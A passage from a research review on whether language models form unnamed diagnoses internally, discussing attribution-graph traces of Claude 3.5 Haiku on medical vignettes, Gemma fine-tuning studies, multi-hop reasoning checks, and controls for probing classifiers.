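To test whether the preeclampsia features affected the answer, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them all and left the prompt unchanged. This switched off the features for symptoms associated with preeclampsia and changed the model's most likely answer from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, which the researchers describe as a common symptom of biliary disorders such as cholecystitis.

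The best evidence in the case study is that inhibiting the preeclampsia features changed the model's first choice. This should have had little effect if the model had reached "visual disturbances" mainly through a direct link from words like "headache" and "gestation". The new answer was also a reasonable thing to ask this patient about, so the intervention doesn't seem to have simply broken the model.

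The response of the symptom features is weaker evidence, since some of these effects match the attribution graph automatically.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude from the graph and the inhibition test that Claude reached its answer indirectly, through the disease. This seems right about the main influence on the answer, but direct links may also have contributed. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model's medical answers generally seem to draw on many heuristics in parallel, some less clinically sound than others. The inhibition test shows that any direct links were too weak to keep "visual disturbances" as the top answer on their own.

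It is less clear which of the inhibited features mattered. The group included features for preeclampsia's symptoms. If those produced most of the effect, the model may have relied more on a cluster of symptoms that often appear together than on a representation of the disease itself. Researchers could test this by inhibiting only the features that respond to the word "preeclampsia".

The switch to decreased appetite also has more than one possible explanation. The biliary features may have determined the answer once the preeclampsia features were inhibited. But loss of appetite accompanies almost any illness that causes nausea and abdominal pain, so the model might have defaulted to a general question. If the biliary features were responsible, inhibiting them as well should make "decreased appetite" less likely. Inhibiting an equally active but unrelated group of features would be a useful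 control.

Inhibiting the preeclampsia features also doesn't show that they are enough to produce the question about vision. The medical case has no test like the swap from Texas to California in the Dallas example. A comparable experiment would use a prompt about a patient with ordinary gallstones, activate the preeclampsia features, and check whether the model's output included a question about her vision.

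Even if the model used preeclampsia to choose its answer, it may not have been doing differential diagnosis. Asking about visual disturbances would help separate the two candidates, because they are common in severe preeclampsia and unusual in gallbladder disease. But the path in the graph runs from preeclampsia to other signs of preeclampsia, so the model could have followed it without comparing the two diseases.

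The second most likely answer, proteinuria, slightly favours this simpler explanation. The prompt asks what the patient is experiencing, but proteinuria is a test result that she couldn't feel. It fits the question "what else is typical of preeclampsia?" better than the one the model received. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the model ever chooses a question because it would separate two closely matched diagnoses.

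### Bleeding around the brain, and meningitis

The second patient is a 35-year-old woman whose severe headache began that morning at the gym. It is at the back of her head, feels much worse than her usual headaches and hasn't improved with ibuprofen. She is also nauseous and a bit dizzy. The model generated a question about neck stiffness, followed by an explanation that this could indicate a subarachnoid haemorrhage, in which blood leaks into the space around the brain.

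Lindsey and colleagues traced what led the model to the word "neck". Features for headache activated features for sudden, "thunderclap" headaches and for subarachnoid haemorrhage, and these made "neck" more likely. Features for neurological symptoms in general also contributed. Much as in the preeclampsia case, a disease that the prompt doesn't name linked the patient's symptoms to a further one.

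A group of features for symptoms of meningitis was also active, even though the researchers note that meningitis isn't a particularly likely diagnosis here. Meningitis is an inflammation of the membranes around the brain, usually from an infection, but the patient has no fever and her headache came on during exercise. The meningitis features received input from the features for headache and subarachnoid haemorrhage.

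The link from subarachnoid haemorrhage to meningitis may mean that the model activated meningitis by association, without any evidence for it in the patient. Blood and infection can both irritate the membranes around the brain, so both conditions cause a stiff neck, and medical texts often discuss them together. A doctor might also think of meningitis here, but would then weigh it against the missing fever. The graph doesn't show whether the model did anything similar. When reading diagnoses from a model's features, an active disease feature need not mean that the model treats that disease as likely.

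The third patient, who is 24, appears to have meningitis. She has a sudden severe headache, confusion, a stiff neck, sensitivity to bright light and a temperature of 102.5°F (about 39°C), and she returned from a college dormitory two days earlier. The model's follow-up question was about a rash, which is sensible because one dangerous form of bacterial meningitis can cause a characteristic rash.

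In the trace, features for neck stiffness or pain activated features for meningitis, which made "rash" more likely. The prompt uses the medical term "nuchal rigidity", so the model had at least connected it with its ordinary meaning. But the summary includes no contribution from the fever, the confusion or the dormitory. Neck stiffness is so closely associated with meningitis that a single learned link between the two could explain the path. This case is therefore better evidence that the model represented meningitis than that it worked out the diagnosis from several findings.

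### Heart failure or a blocked artery

The last and least straightforward patient is a 45-year-old man who has grown more tired and short of breath over the past month. He has trouble keeping up at tennis and needs to rest after climbing stairs. His ankles swell by the end of the day and usually return to normal overnight. The model chose chest pain as the symptom to ask about.

These symptoms suggest heart failure, in which the heart doesn't pump well enough and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. The graph contains features for heart failure, which receive sensible inputs from ankle swelling and shortness of breath. The heart failure features also activate features for coughing and other respiratory symptoms that heart failure can cause.

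However, the graph also contains features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which blood flow to the heart muscle suddenly drops. Both groups of features, along with features for cardiovascular symptoms in general, made "chest" more likely. The symptoms in the prompt gave only weak input to the acute coronary syndrome features, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't clearly tell what had activated them.

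The general heart features might have activated acute coronary syndrome by association, much as subarachnoid haemorrhage seems to have activated meningitis. The patient's age and sex might have contributed. Or the heart symptoms might have first activated the question about chest pain, which doctors routinely ask such patients, and the question might then have activated the disease. The published description doesn't show which explanation is right.

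The model's own explanation was much tidier. In it, the model listed heart attack, unstable angina and other causes of chest pain, and wrote that the answer would change how urgently the patient needed further tests. This is good medical reasoning, and asking about chest pain is also an excellent way to tell the two conditions apart, because acute coronary syndrome more typically causes sudden, severe pain. But the researchers say the graph doesn't clearly show that the model compared how likely the pain was under each diagnosis, or that the danger of acute coronary syndrome influenced its choice. The graph therefore doesn't confirm the reasons in the explanation, whereas in the preeclampsia case the two at least matched on the disease.

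The three shorter cases are also less secure than the first because Lindsey and colleagues report no inhibition tests for them.

### How far the findings extend

Lindsey and colleagues describe the preeclampsia case and the three others as quite simple, with "textbook" symptoms, and present them as a proof of concept. Claude's training data probably included many descriptions of preeclampsia that list the same findings, so the cases are a weak test of whether it can work out a disease from an unfamiliar combination of symptoms. Real patients often have two illnesses at once, leave out important details or mention irrelevant ones, and the four cases include little of this.

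The researchers also chose which traces to publish. Tracing succeeded on about a quarter of their prompts, but that figure covers every subject they studied, including arithmetic and poetry, and they don't give a separate one for medicine. The published cases therefore show that a model can form an unnamed diagnosis and use it, but not how often this happens. A trace can fail because the tools missed the relevant features, so the failed traces aren't evidence against unnamed diagnoses. Even the researchers' dictionary of 30 million features reproduces the model's activations imperfectly.

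The diagrams also depend on human judgement, because the researchers labelled and grouped the features by hand. They acknowledge that the diagrams are subjective simplifications. But they settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust the "preeclampsia" group to get a better result.

Medical labels are particularly easy to dispute. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, imagine a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) and another "unstable angina". These conditions overlap so much that a few example texts might not show which label is right. Similarly, a group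 labelled "preeclampsia" could instead represent dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy.

Grouping by hand also limits how many cases researchers can study. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features from their descriptions. On questions like the one about Dallas, it recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also used it to annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a model pick out the interesting ones for people to check. The same approach could make it practical to trace hundreds of patient cases, including ones whose graphs are uninformative. Medicine would be harder because several diagnoses may be reasonable for one patient, whereas the step between Dallas and Austin is clearly Texas.

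Another concern is that the type of transcoder used to build these graphs tends to shorten chains of features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests such transcoders on a small artificial model whose workings are known exactly. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links and still match the model's behaviour, and the usual penalty on active features favoured this replacement. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where different types of transcoder sometimes led to quite different explanations of the same behaviour.

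This bias is unlikely to have created the step through preeclampsia, but it could have distorted how strong the inputs appeared. Pregnancy might have influenced the preeclampsia features through steps that the graph omits, and the features for acute coronary syndrome might have had a clearer source than the graph shows.

Even a perfectly accurate trace of how the model handled the first patient wouldn't tell us much about other diseases. Queloz and Beckmann argue that it can justify trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because the connections it reveals are specific to preeclampsia. They contrast it with an addition mechanism in the open model Llama-3.1-8B, where the same 28 neurons handle both ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. Finding such a general mechanism gives some reason to trust the model on untested sums. The four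 medical graphs have a similar overall shape, but Lindsey and colleagues don't identify a shared mechanism that would work for diseases in general.

Other groups have since applied the tracing method to small open models and reproduced many of the original findings, according to a joint Neuronpedia post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The researchers also found that the parts of an activation that the transcoders fail to capture often block a trace. Each graph shows how a model handled one prompt, so general conclusions require comparing many related prompts. These replications increase confidence in the method more than in the preeclampsia result.

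No one appears to have published a repeat of the preeclampsia experiment on a newer Claude model. Some later work traces medical models, but for other purposes. For example, SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools* provides transcoders for studying why MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, changes its answers when someone rewords a question. In the closest follow-up, *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues traced diagnostic prompts in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B and found both direct links from symptoms to diseases and paths with intermediate steps.

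## Do other models form a disease concept, or match symptoms directly to answers?

In a study from March 2026, Tan and colleagues traced the internal steps of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, before and after training it further on medical questions. In their main example, the path through intermediate medical concepts made much more medical sense after the extra training. But they examined few cases closely, and most studies of other models have addressed a different question.

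### Gemma 2 2B before and after medical training

Fine-tuning, or further training, changes a model's weights, so transcoders made for the original model no longer fit. When Tan and colleagues put the original transcoders into the fine-tuned model, the replacement model almost never predicted the right next token. Training a new set from scratch would have taken about a billion tokens of text and 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

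They avoided this problem by limiting what the fine-tuning could change. They froze the model's attention and updated only its multilayer perceptrons, the part that transcoders replace, using about 24,000 medical questions from three datasets. They then trained the original transcoders on the same questions and finished with a short round of training them to match the fine-tuned perceptrons' outputs. This took about a million tokens and 12 minutes on the same chip. The resulting replacement model predicted next tokens about as well as those whose transcoders had been trained from scratch.

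The transcoders in this method first learn from the correct answers rather than from the fine-tuned model, so some of the paths in the fine-tuned model's graphs might come from the transcoders' own medical training. Tan and colleagues argue that the transcoders should still end up computing the same thing as the perceptrons, but their proof assumes infinitely wide networks, and they acknowledge that real networks may behave differently.

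In one example, the original model read a list of symptoms and correctly predicted diabetes. Most of the support for this answer came through direct links from the symptoms to the disease, which the researchers call pattern matching. The graph also contained longer paths through other medical concepts, some of which were medically wrong.

Pattern matching is compatible here with a good representation of diabetes. In the preeclampsia case, the disease was a step on the way to a further symptom. Here the disease is the answer, so a direct link from a symptom to diabetes skips only the concepts in between, such as high blood sugar. Doctors often recognise common diseases in much the same way.

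The most detailed example is a patient with HIV whose symptoms include fever, weight loss and thrush, a yeast infection. The original model had direct links from these symptoms to HIV. It also had a longer path from fever to flu, then to pneumococcal infection (a common bacterial cause of pneumonia), and then to tuberculosis. The longer path had more influence, and the model got the diagnosis wrong. Tan and colleagues count this path as false reasoning because a different bacterium causes tuberculosis. Tuberculosis could explain the fever and weight loss, but HIV explains the thrush much better. In this case the model would have done better to rely on the direct links.

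After fine-tuning, the main path ran from viruses and other pathogens to opportunistic infections (which mostly affect people with weakened immunity), then to immune deficiency, and finally to HIV, which was now the model's most likely answer. These steps resemble the short summary of the problem that a doctor might form before naming a disease.

How typical this improvement is remains unclear. The paper shows graphs from both before and after fine-tuning only for HIV, and its diabetes graph comes from the original model. To look for a broader pattern, the researchers hand-labelled features from ten selected samples as belonging to correct or incorrect reasoning. The fine-tuned model activated more of the "correct" features and fewer of the "incorrect" ones. But ten samples is very few, and the labels depend on the researchers' view of which paths were sound.

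HIV may also be an unusually favourable example. Across eight diseases, fine-tuning changed the model's activations more for HIV, migraine and psoriasis than for common diseases such as diabetes and cancer. The model's accuracy on a benchmark of uncommon patient cases rose only from 50.8% to 52.3%. If fine-tuning had replaced poor reasoning with sound reasoning across many diseases, accuracy would probably have risen more.

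The paper also reports no interventions on the features in these paths. A natural test would have been to inhibit the "immune deficiency" feature and check whether the model became less likely to output HIV. Without such a test, the evidence is weaker than it is for preeclampsia in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Where larger models process symptoms, diseases and drugs

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) is a broader but much coarser study. It looked for the layers that handle different kinds of medical information in five open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B.

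The researchers used four techniques. UMAP reduces activations to fewer dimensions while keeping similar ones close together, so that researchers can see which prompts form groups. Saliency measures how sensitive the model's error on an expected answer is to small changes in each layer's weights. Lesioning skips a layer, and another language model then grades how much worse the response is. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt into another, one layer at a time.

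The techniques suggested that Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, processes symptoms in layers 0–9 and 15–40, diseases in layers 0–5 and possibly 27–37, and drugs in layers 15–45. Most medical processing therefore seemed to happen in the first half of the model. In Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, most analyses suggested that it happens in the second half.

The ranges for symptoms, diseases and drugs in Llama overlap heavily, so they don't show a clear order from symptoms to disease to drug. They also come from separate prompts, so they can't show that the model identified a disease as a step toward choosing a drug for any one patient.

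Whether the results say anything about unnamed diagnoses depends on the prompts:

| Result | Example prompt | Does the prompt name the disease? |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping of diseases with UMAP | A patient diagnosed with COPD, a long-term lung disease | Yes |
| Saliency for diseases | Fever, a productive cough and crackles in the chest | No, the model has to answer "pneumonia" |
| Lesioning for diseases | A long-term cough, shortness of breath and wheezing | No, the model has to give the diagnosis |
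| Patching for diseases | Chest pain with either shortness of breath or coughing | No, the model has to answer "angina" or "pneumonia" |
| Patching for symptoms | Migraine, with "headache" as the expected answer | Yes |
| Patching for drugs | Depression, with "sertraline" as the expected answer | Yes |
| Disease progression | Someone with mild tremors in one hand | No, and the model isn't asked for it |

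The grouping of diseases comes from prompts that name them, and even there the groups are faint. Marinescu and colleagues measured them with the silhouette score,

*s = (b − a) / max(a, b)*,

where *a* is a prompt's average distance from the others in its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 5, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and a score below 0 means that prompts tend to be closer to another group than to their own. With diseases grouped by medical specialty, the best layer scored 0.16 in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen. Gemma and MedGemma scored slightly below zero even at their best layers.

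These low silhouette scores don't mean the information is missing. On a different task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' probes for broad categories of illness reached an average AUROC of 0.90–0.93 on ten of their eleven models, which included several versions of Gemma 3. A probe can pick out the few directions that separate the categories, while a silhouette score also reflects everything else that differs between the prompts.

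Only the saliency, lesioning and patching prompts for diseases required the models to infer a disease from findings. In all of these prompts, the disease was also the answer, so the layers that stood out may have been preparing the next word. The study provides evidence about where models process a diagnosis they are about to name, but not about whether they form one they don't name.

### Disease progression that seems to loop back

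To study how models represent worsening disease, Marinescu and colleagues wrote nine short sentences for each of four diseases (Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, COVID-19 and COPD), starting with a healthy person and ending with someone who has just died. If a model represented worsening illness as steady movement away from health, each sentence's activation would be further from the healthy sentence's activation than the previous sentence's was.

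Llama 3.3 70B often didn't represent disease stages in order of progression. Late stages were often closer to the healthy stage than earlier ones were, particularly for Parkinson's and COPD. For Alzheimer's, stages 2–4 were, at many layers, closer to death than some later stages were. The researchers describe the pattern as circular.

The experiment compares stages within a disease and doesn't test whether the model recognised which disease it was, even though none of these sentences names it. The second COVID-19 sentence mentions only mild fatigue, which has many possible causes.

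The wording may also explain part of the pattern. For Parkinson's, the stage closest to the healthy one at most layers was stage 7, "Someone is unable to walk without assistance." The healthy sentence also begins with "Someone is", whereas stages 2–6 all begin with "Someone has" or "Someone experiences". The two sentences may be close in Llama's activations because their grammar is similar. Writing each stage in several ways would test this. UMAP also preserves close neighbours better than long distances, so a loop on the map might not be a loop in the original activations.

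### How a model can answer correctly without the middle step

Researchers have developed ways to rule out shortcuts like the one from Dallas straight to Austin. The methods most useful for studying unnamed diagnoses come from work on questions that combine two facts.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate step is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could produce that answer without inferring the year. It might have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it links them directly, or it might guess "United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

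Yang and colleagues used several checks to exclude these shortcuts:

- They kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. The actual training data of most models is secret, so these documents served as a substitute.
- They removed the specific information from each question, for example by replacing "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person". If a model still gave the right answer, they excluded the question for that model.
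- They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately.
- They discarded responses in which the model wrote out the intermediate step or listed several possible answers.

The results depended heavily on the type of intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered 83% and 85% of the questions correctly when it was a country, but only 7% and 6% when it was a year. Overall scores were about three times as high on a similar dataset without these checks. These figures are for models from 2024, but they show that shortcuts can greatly inflate scores and that success with one type of intermediate step doesn't guarantee success with another. A model might likewise combine facts well when the intermediate step is a common disease and badly when it is a rare one.

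Yang and colleagues also looked for the intermediate step inside Mistral 7B, a small open model. They copied activations from the two-step questions into other prompts and checked whether the model then wrote the country or year. It wrote the intermediate answer more often when that answer was a country, and two-step scores were also better for those questions. This is fairly weak evidence that good answers came through the intermediate step, because the correlation is across only two types of question.

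A model can also form the intermediate step and then fail to use it. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama 2 7B 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model named the right person in 52% of cases, but in 42% it stopped at the intermediate person, here Mozart's mother. In medicine, a model asked for a treatment might similarly answer "Addison's disease", which would be wrong but would show that it had worked out the disease.

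Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of an intermediate step in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly which combinations each model had seen. In an eight-layer model, the intermediate step was clear by layer 5. They replaced the activation for that step with one for the same step taken from a different fact, then checked whether the final answer stayed correct.

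Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong, so the model's representation of the intermediate step still depended on the fact that had produced it. Later in training, the answer usually stayed correct after the swap, and the model became able to answer new two-step questions at about the same time. Adding random noise in the same place made the answers worse, so the model needed the activation there.

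The same model's accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had only appeared on its own in training, even though the model had learned both facts and formed the intermediate step. Zhang and colleagues found that the upper layers had learned to output a completed answer rather than work one out from the intermediate step. Naming the wrong treatment is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't represent the disease.

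### From symptoms to a disease to its treatment

Researchers could apply these checks to the man with darkened skin, low sodium and high potassium. They would first confirm that the model names Addison's disease from his description and, separately, that it names hydrocortisone as a treatment for Addison's disease. They would then give it the description followed by "The medicine he needs is", and discard any response that names the disease before the drug. They would also remove the findings and ask what medicine "a patient" needs. If the model still answered hydrocortisone, researchers could not use this case to tell whether it had inferred the disease.

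The hardest part is ruling out a direct link from the symptoms to the drug. Most pages about Addison's disease mention dark skin, low sodium and hydrocortisone together, so the document check that Yang and colleagues used would eliminate nearly every textbook disease.

Researchers could make direct matching less likely by asking for something that writers seldom mention near the symptoms. Yang and colleagues found that answers differed in this way in an older set of questions about celebrities. For every question about the capital of a celebrity's country, at least one document mentioned both the celebrity and the answer. This was true for only 21% of the questions about the country's name in Urdu. A medical version could ask for the code that hospitals use for the man's disease. A correct code would be better evidence than a correct drug that the model had formed an unnamed diagnosis, though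 it would show less about whether the model uses the diagnosis to choose a treatment.

Researchers could also compare diseases that share symptoms but need different treatments. Addison's disease and haemochromatosis can both cause fatigue and darkened skin, but regularly removing blood is the usual treatment only for haemochromatosis. A model that relied on "darkened skin" alone would confuse the two.

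The swap that Zhang and colleagues used would make the test stronger. Researchers could take an activation from a very different description of Addison's disease, perhaps a woman with vomiting, low blood pressure and low blood sugar, and insert it into the man's case. If the model represents the disease in the same way for both patients, it should still recommend hydrocortisone. An activation from a patient with haemochromatosis should instead make it recommend removing blood. These results would be strong evidence that the model represents the disease itself, although a failed swap would be hard to interpret.

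No one appears to have published this full test for a medical chain. Marinescu and colleagues' drug prompts name the patient's condition, so the models didn't need to infer it from symptoms. Tan and colleagues stopped at the disease and didn't ask about treatment.

### Probes for individual diseases

A more direct approach would be to train probes to recognise individual diseases from a model's activations on text that never names them. No published study appears to have done this for a range of diseases in general-purpose language models, but several have done part of it.

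Vaidyanathan and colleagues come closest in scale, with 8,617 discharge notes, but their categories are broad and they left the "Discharge Diagnosis" section in each note. Their printed list of categories also pairs several names with the wrong codes, such as giving the sense organs the codes for heart and circulatory disease. This may be only a printing mistake, but the same list appears in the models' prompt.

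Their results do suggest that the features responded to more than disease names. They took the ten sparse autoencoder features that best identified each category and counted how many were active on different texts. A bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated only two or three of the ten in the Qwen models. Full notes from a neighbouring category activated fewer than one on average, so the features weren't just responding to long medical documents. When the researchers applied their directions to questions written by patients without retraining, the directions kept 45–86% of their advantage over chance in the Qwen models. This is reasonable evidence that models represent the general type of illness a text describes.

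*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a probe for a single condition, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), in models given chest X-rays. At the last layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 for MedGemma, 0.79 for Lingshu, 0.61 for HuatuoGPT and 0.55 for Qwen. Lingshu, HuatuoGPT and Qwen share the same underlying model, so the probe's performance depended on more than the architecture. Detecting a collapsed lung in an image is a different task from inferring a disease from a written list of findings.

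Some studies probe models built for diagnosis. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) trains probes at each layer of language models that detect dementia. A model that has learned to separate people with and without dementia should represent that distinction, so a successful probe of it is little evidence about whether a general model forms the diagnosis unprompted.

*Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data Mining in Liver Disease* may have the nearest design. It uses three models with about eight billion parameters each to encode clinical text, and sorts liver disease into three classes. It also lists keywords that could leak the right class. But choosing among three classes of liver disease is a much narrower task than diagnosing a patient without knowing which organ is affected.

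Researchers already have several ways to make clinical text that doesn't name the diagnosis, so a lack of suitable text isn't the main obstacle. For *LatentDx* (2026), a system for diagnosing rare diseases, GPT-5.5 wrote patient descriptions from lists of symptoms without seeing the name of the disease or the gene that causes it. The researchers then screened the descriptions for diagnostic labels. *Multifaceted Natural Language Processing Task–Based Evaluation of Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers* replaced disease names in Korean and English medical records with blanks and had models choose from 63 names. Both studies test the diagnosis a system gives, and neither probes its activations.

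Removing only the disease's name may not be enough. In the protocol for *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study of an inherited connective tissue disorder, researchers plan to mask the name and closely related words such as "hypermobility", then compare the classifier's performance with and without the masking. They chose this test because the charts of undiagnosed patients won't contain those words.

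So far, only a few traced cases give direct evidence that a model forms a specific diagnosis without naming it and then uses it. The main one is the preeclampsia case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Gemma 2 2B cases add evidence about the steps leading up to a diagnosis, but in those cases the model's next word was the name of the disease.

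## Does a successful probe show that the model inferred the condition?

A probe that picks out patients with Addison's disease from a model's activations could cover far more cases than the few researchers have traced by hand. But it could succeed without the model having inferred the disease. The wording of the vignettes may reveal the diagnosis, the probe itself may learn the task, or the dataset may contain a marker unrelated to medicine. Researchers can check for each of these.

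### When the words give the diagnosis away

If most of the Addison's vignettes mention darkened skin and few of the others do, a probe can score well by detecting the word "darkened". The usual check is a word-count baseline, which is the same kind of classifier trained only on how often each word appears. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. If the probe's AUROC is 0.92 and the baseline's is 0.90, the activations add very little beyond the word counts.

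A classifier that uses only word counts can do about as well as a probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's answer would be correct from 48 tokens that came before the answer. Given one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. A TF-IDF classifier, which uses weighted word counts, reached 75% with the same 48 tokens.

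A tie like this is inconclusive, because the model may have used the same words to infer the condition. Beating the baseline is also inconclusive. A baseline that only counts words can't distinguish "fever but no rash" from "rash but no fever", so a probe could beat it just because the activations preserve word order.

A stricter control uses texts with the same words but different meanings. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a test in which the small open model Qwen3-0.6B was given lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. One true conclusion was that an application builds successfully and its module counts as tested. The false version swapped "application" and "module". On 73 such false conclusions, which used almost the same words as the true ones, the probe's AUROC was still 0.90.

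They also removed the premises, which should have made the task impossible. The probe's overall AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82. Much of its success therefore came from how plausible each conclusion sounded by itself. On conclusions with swapped roles, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.59. A medical study could likewise delete the key findings and test the probe on what is left.

### When the probe learns the task itself

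With few patients, a probe can separate almost any two groups in the training data, even groups chosen at random. Testing the probe on new patients reveals most of this overfitting. If a probe retrained on shuffled diagnoses still has an AUROC well above 0.5 on new patients, there is probably a leak between the training and test sets, such as one version of a patient in the training set and another in the test set.

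Shuffling gives each patient an unrelated label, so nothing the probe learns would help it label new patients. A control task is a stricter test because its random labels follow a rule. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A medical version could randomly assign a label of 1 or 0 to each main complaint, so that every patient with dizziness gets 1 and every patient with back pain gets 0. A probe could memorise these labels and apply them to new patients, although they mean nothing.

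The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as

*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*.

If a probe is 90% accurate for Addison's disease and 85% accurate for the random complaint labels, its selectivity is only five percentage points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy when labelling parts of speech, which is a good argument for keeping probes simple.

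Control labels work best when they target a likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. In medicine, one could shuffle diagnoses only among patients with the same main complaint.

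Selectivity can also mislead. One type of probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% accuracy on random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. If activations identify each word, a probe can use them to look up the word's random label.

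### When the dataset contains a hidden marker

A probe might detect where the notes came from instead of the diagnosis, for example if all the Addison's patients come from one hospital that uses a template or from one author who writes long histories. Shuffling the labels won't reveal this, because these features are correlated with the diagnosis in that dataset. Such markers can be highly predictive. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), labels depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, and for Qwen, the identity of the identifier alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.98.

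Researchers can train simple classifiers on suspected markers, such as the length or source of a text. They should also test the probe on presentations of the disease absent from its training data. For example, they could train it on patients with fatigue and darkened skin, then test it on patients with vomiting and low blood pressure. A random split is a much easier test because it often puts near-copies of the same case in both the training and test sets. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by training on 29 of 30 logical structures, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each structure. In medicine, the unseen presentations should also come from a different source, or the same markers may appear in the test data.

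### How well medical correctness probes hold up

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto ran many of these checks in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (September 2026). They used 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question in the language of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet user, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one.

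The researchers then asked four open models with 2–8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the question, using the textbook versions of 400 questions. On the textbook versions of the other 100, the mean AUROC was 0.775, with scores ranging from 0.733 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.802 for Llama 3 8B.

With shuffled labels, the average across all layers was 0.488, close to chance. But the layers the researchers picked for their high test scores averaged 0.54–0.58, which shows how much picking layers this way can inflate a result.

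They next changed one aspect of the questions at a time:

| Change | AUROC after the change | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.73 for patients' questions, 0.70 for casual writing, 0.63 for clinical notes | About 0.10 |
| Medical specialties absent from training | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| MMLU-medical, a mixed set of medical questions | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.56 | 0.21 |

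The loss across writing styles is modest considering how different a clinical note is from a textbook. The probes also worked on 84 real questions from an online forum for the two larger models, with AUROCs of 0.695 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.680 for Llama 3 8B, but did much worse for the smaller ones, at 0.606 and 0.542. People wrote these questions, but Claude wrote the claims that the probes judged.

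The drop on MedMCQA is harder to explain. The researchers had Claude rewrite 100 short MedMCQA questions as MedQA-style vignettes without changing the answers, but the AUROC hardly changed (0.559, against 0.561). They suspect, by elimination, that MedMCQA's wrong answers are unusually misleading to the models.

Mishra and colleagues also found a hidden marker in their own data. Claude tended to make correct answers longer, so a classifier given only the word count scored 0.60–0.77 on the rewritten texts. They repeated the experiment with the original MedQA options, where length was almost useless (0.52), and the probes still averaged 0.653. They reasonably conclude that length can't explain the whole signal.

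However, 0.653 is well below 0.775 and about the same as the main probes' score on MMLU-medical. Part of the apparent loss on other exams may therefore come from testing on answers that Claude had not rewritten. When Claude rewrote MedMCQA's answers as well as its questions, the MedQA probes' score rose to 0.727. This result fits that explanation, although full-sentence answers may also be easier for a model to judge than short options.

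Mishra and colleagues found that the probes had at most a small advantage over the probability each model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The probes' AUROC was 0.05 higher for Gemma 2 2B and 0.04 higher for Gemma 3 4B, but the two methods were within 0.01 of each other on Qwen and Llama. The probes clearly beat the model's uncertainty about each token and the consistency of its answers, which were both weaker measures.

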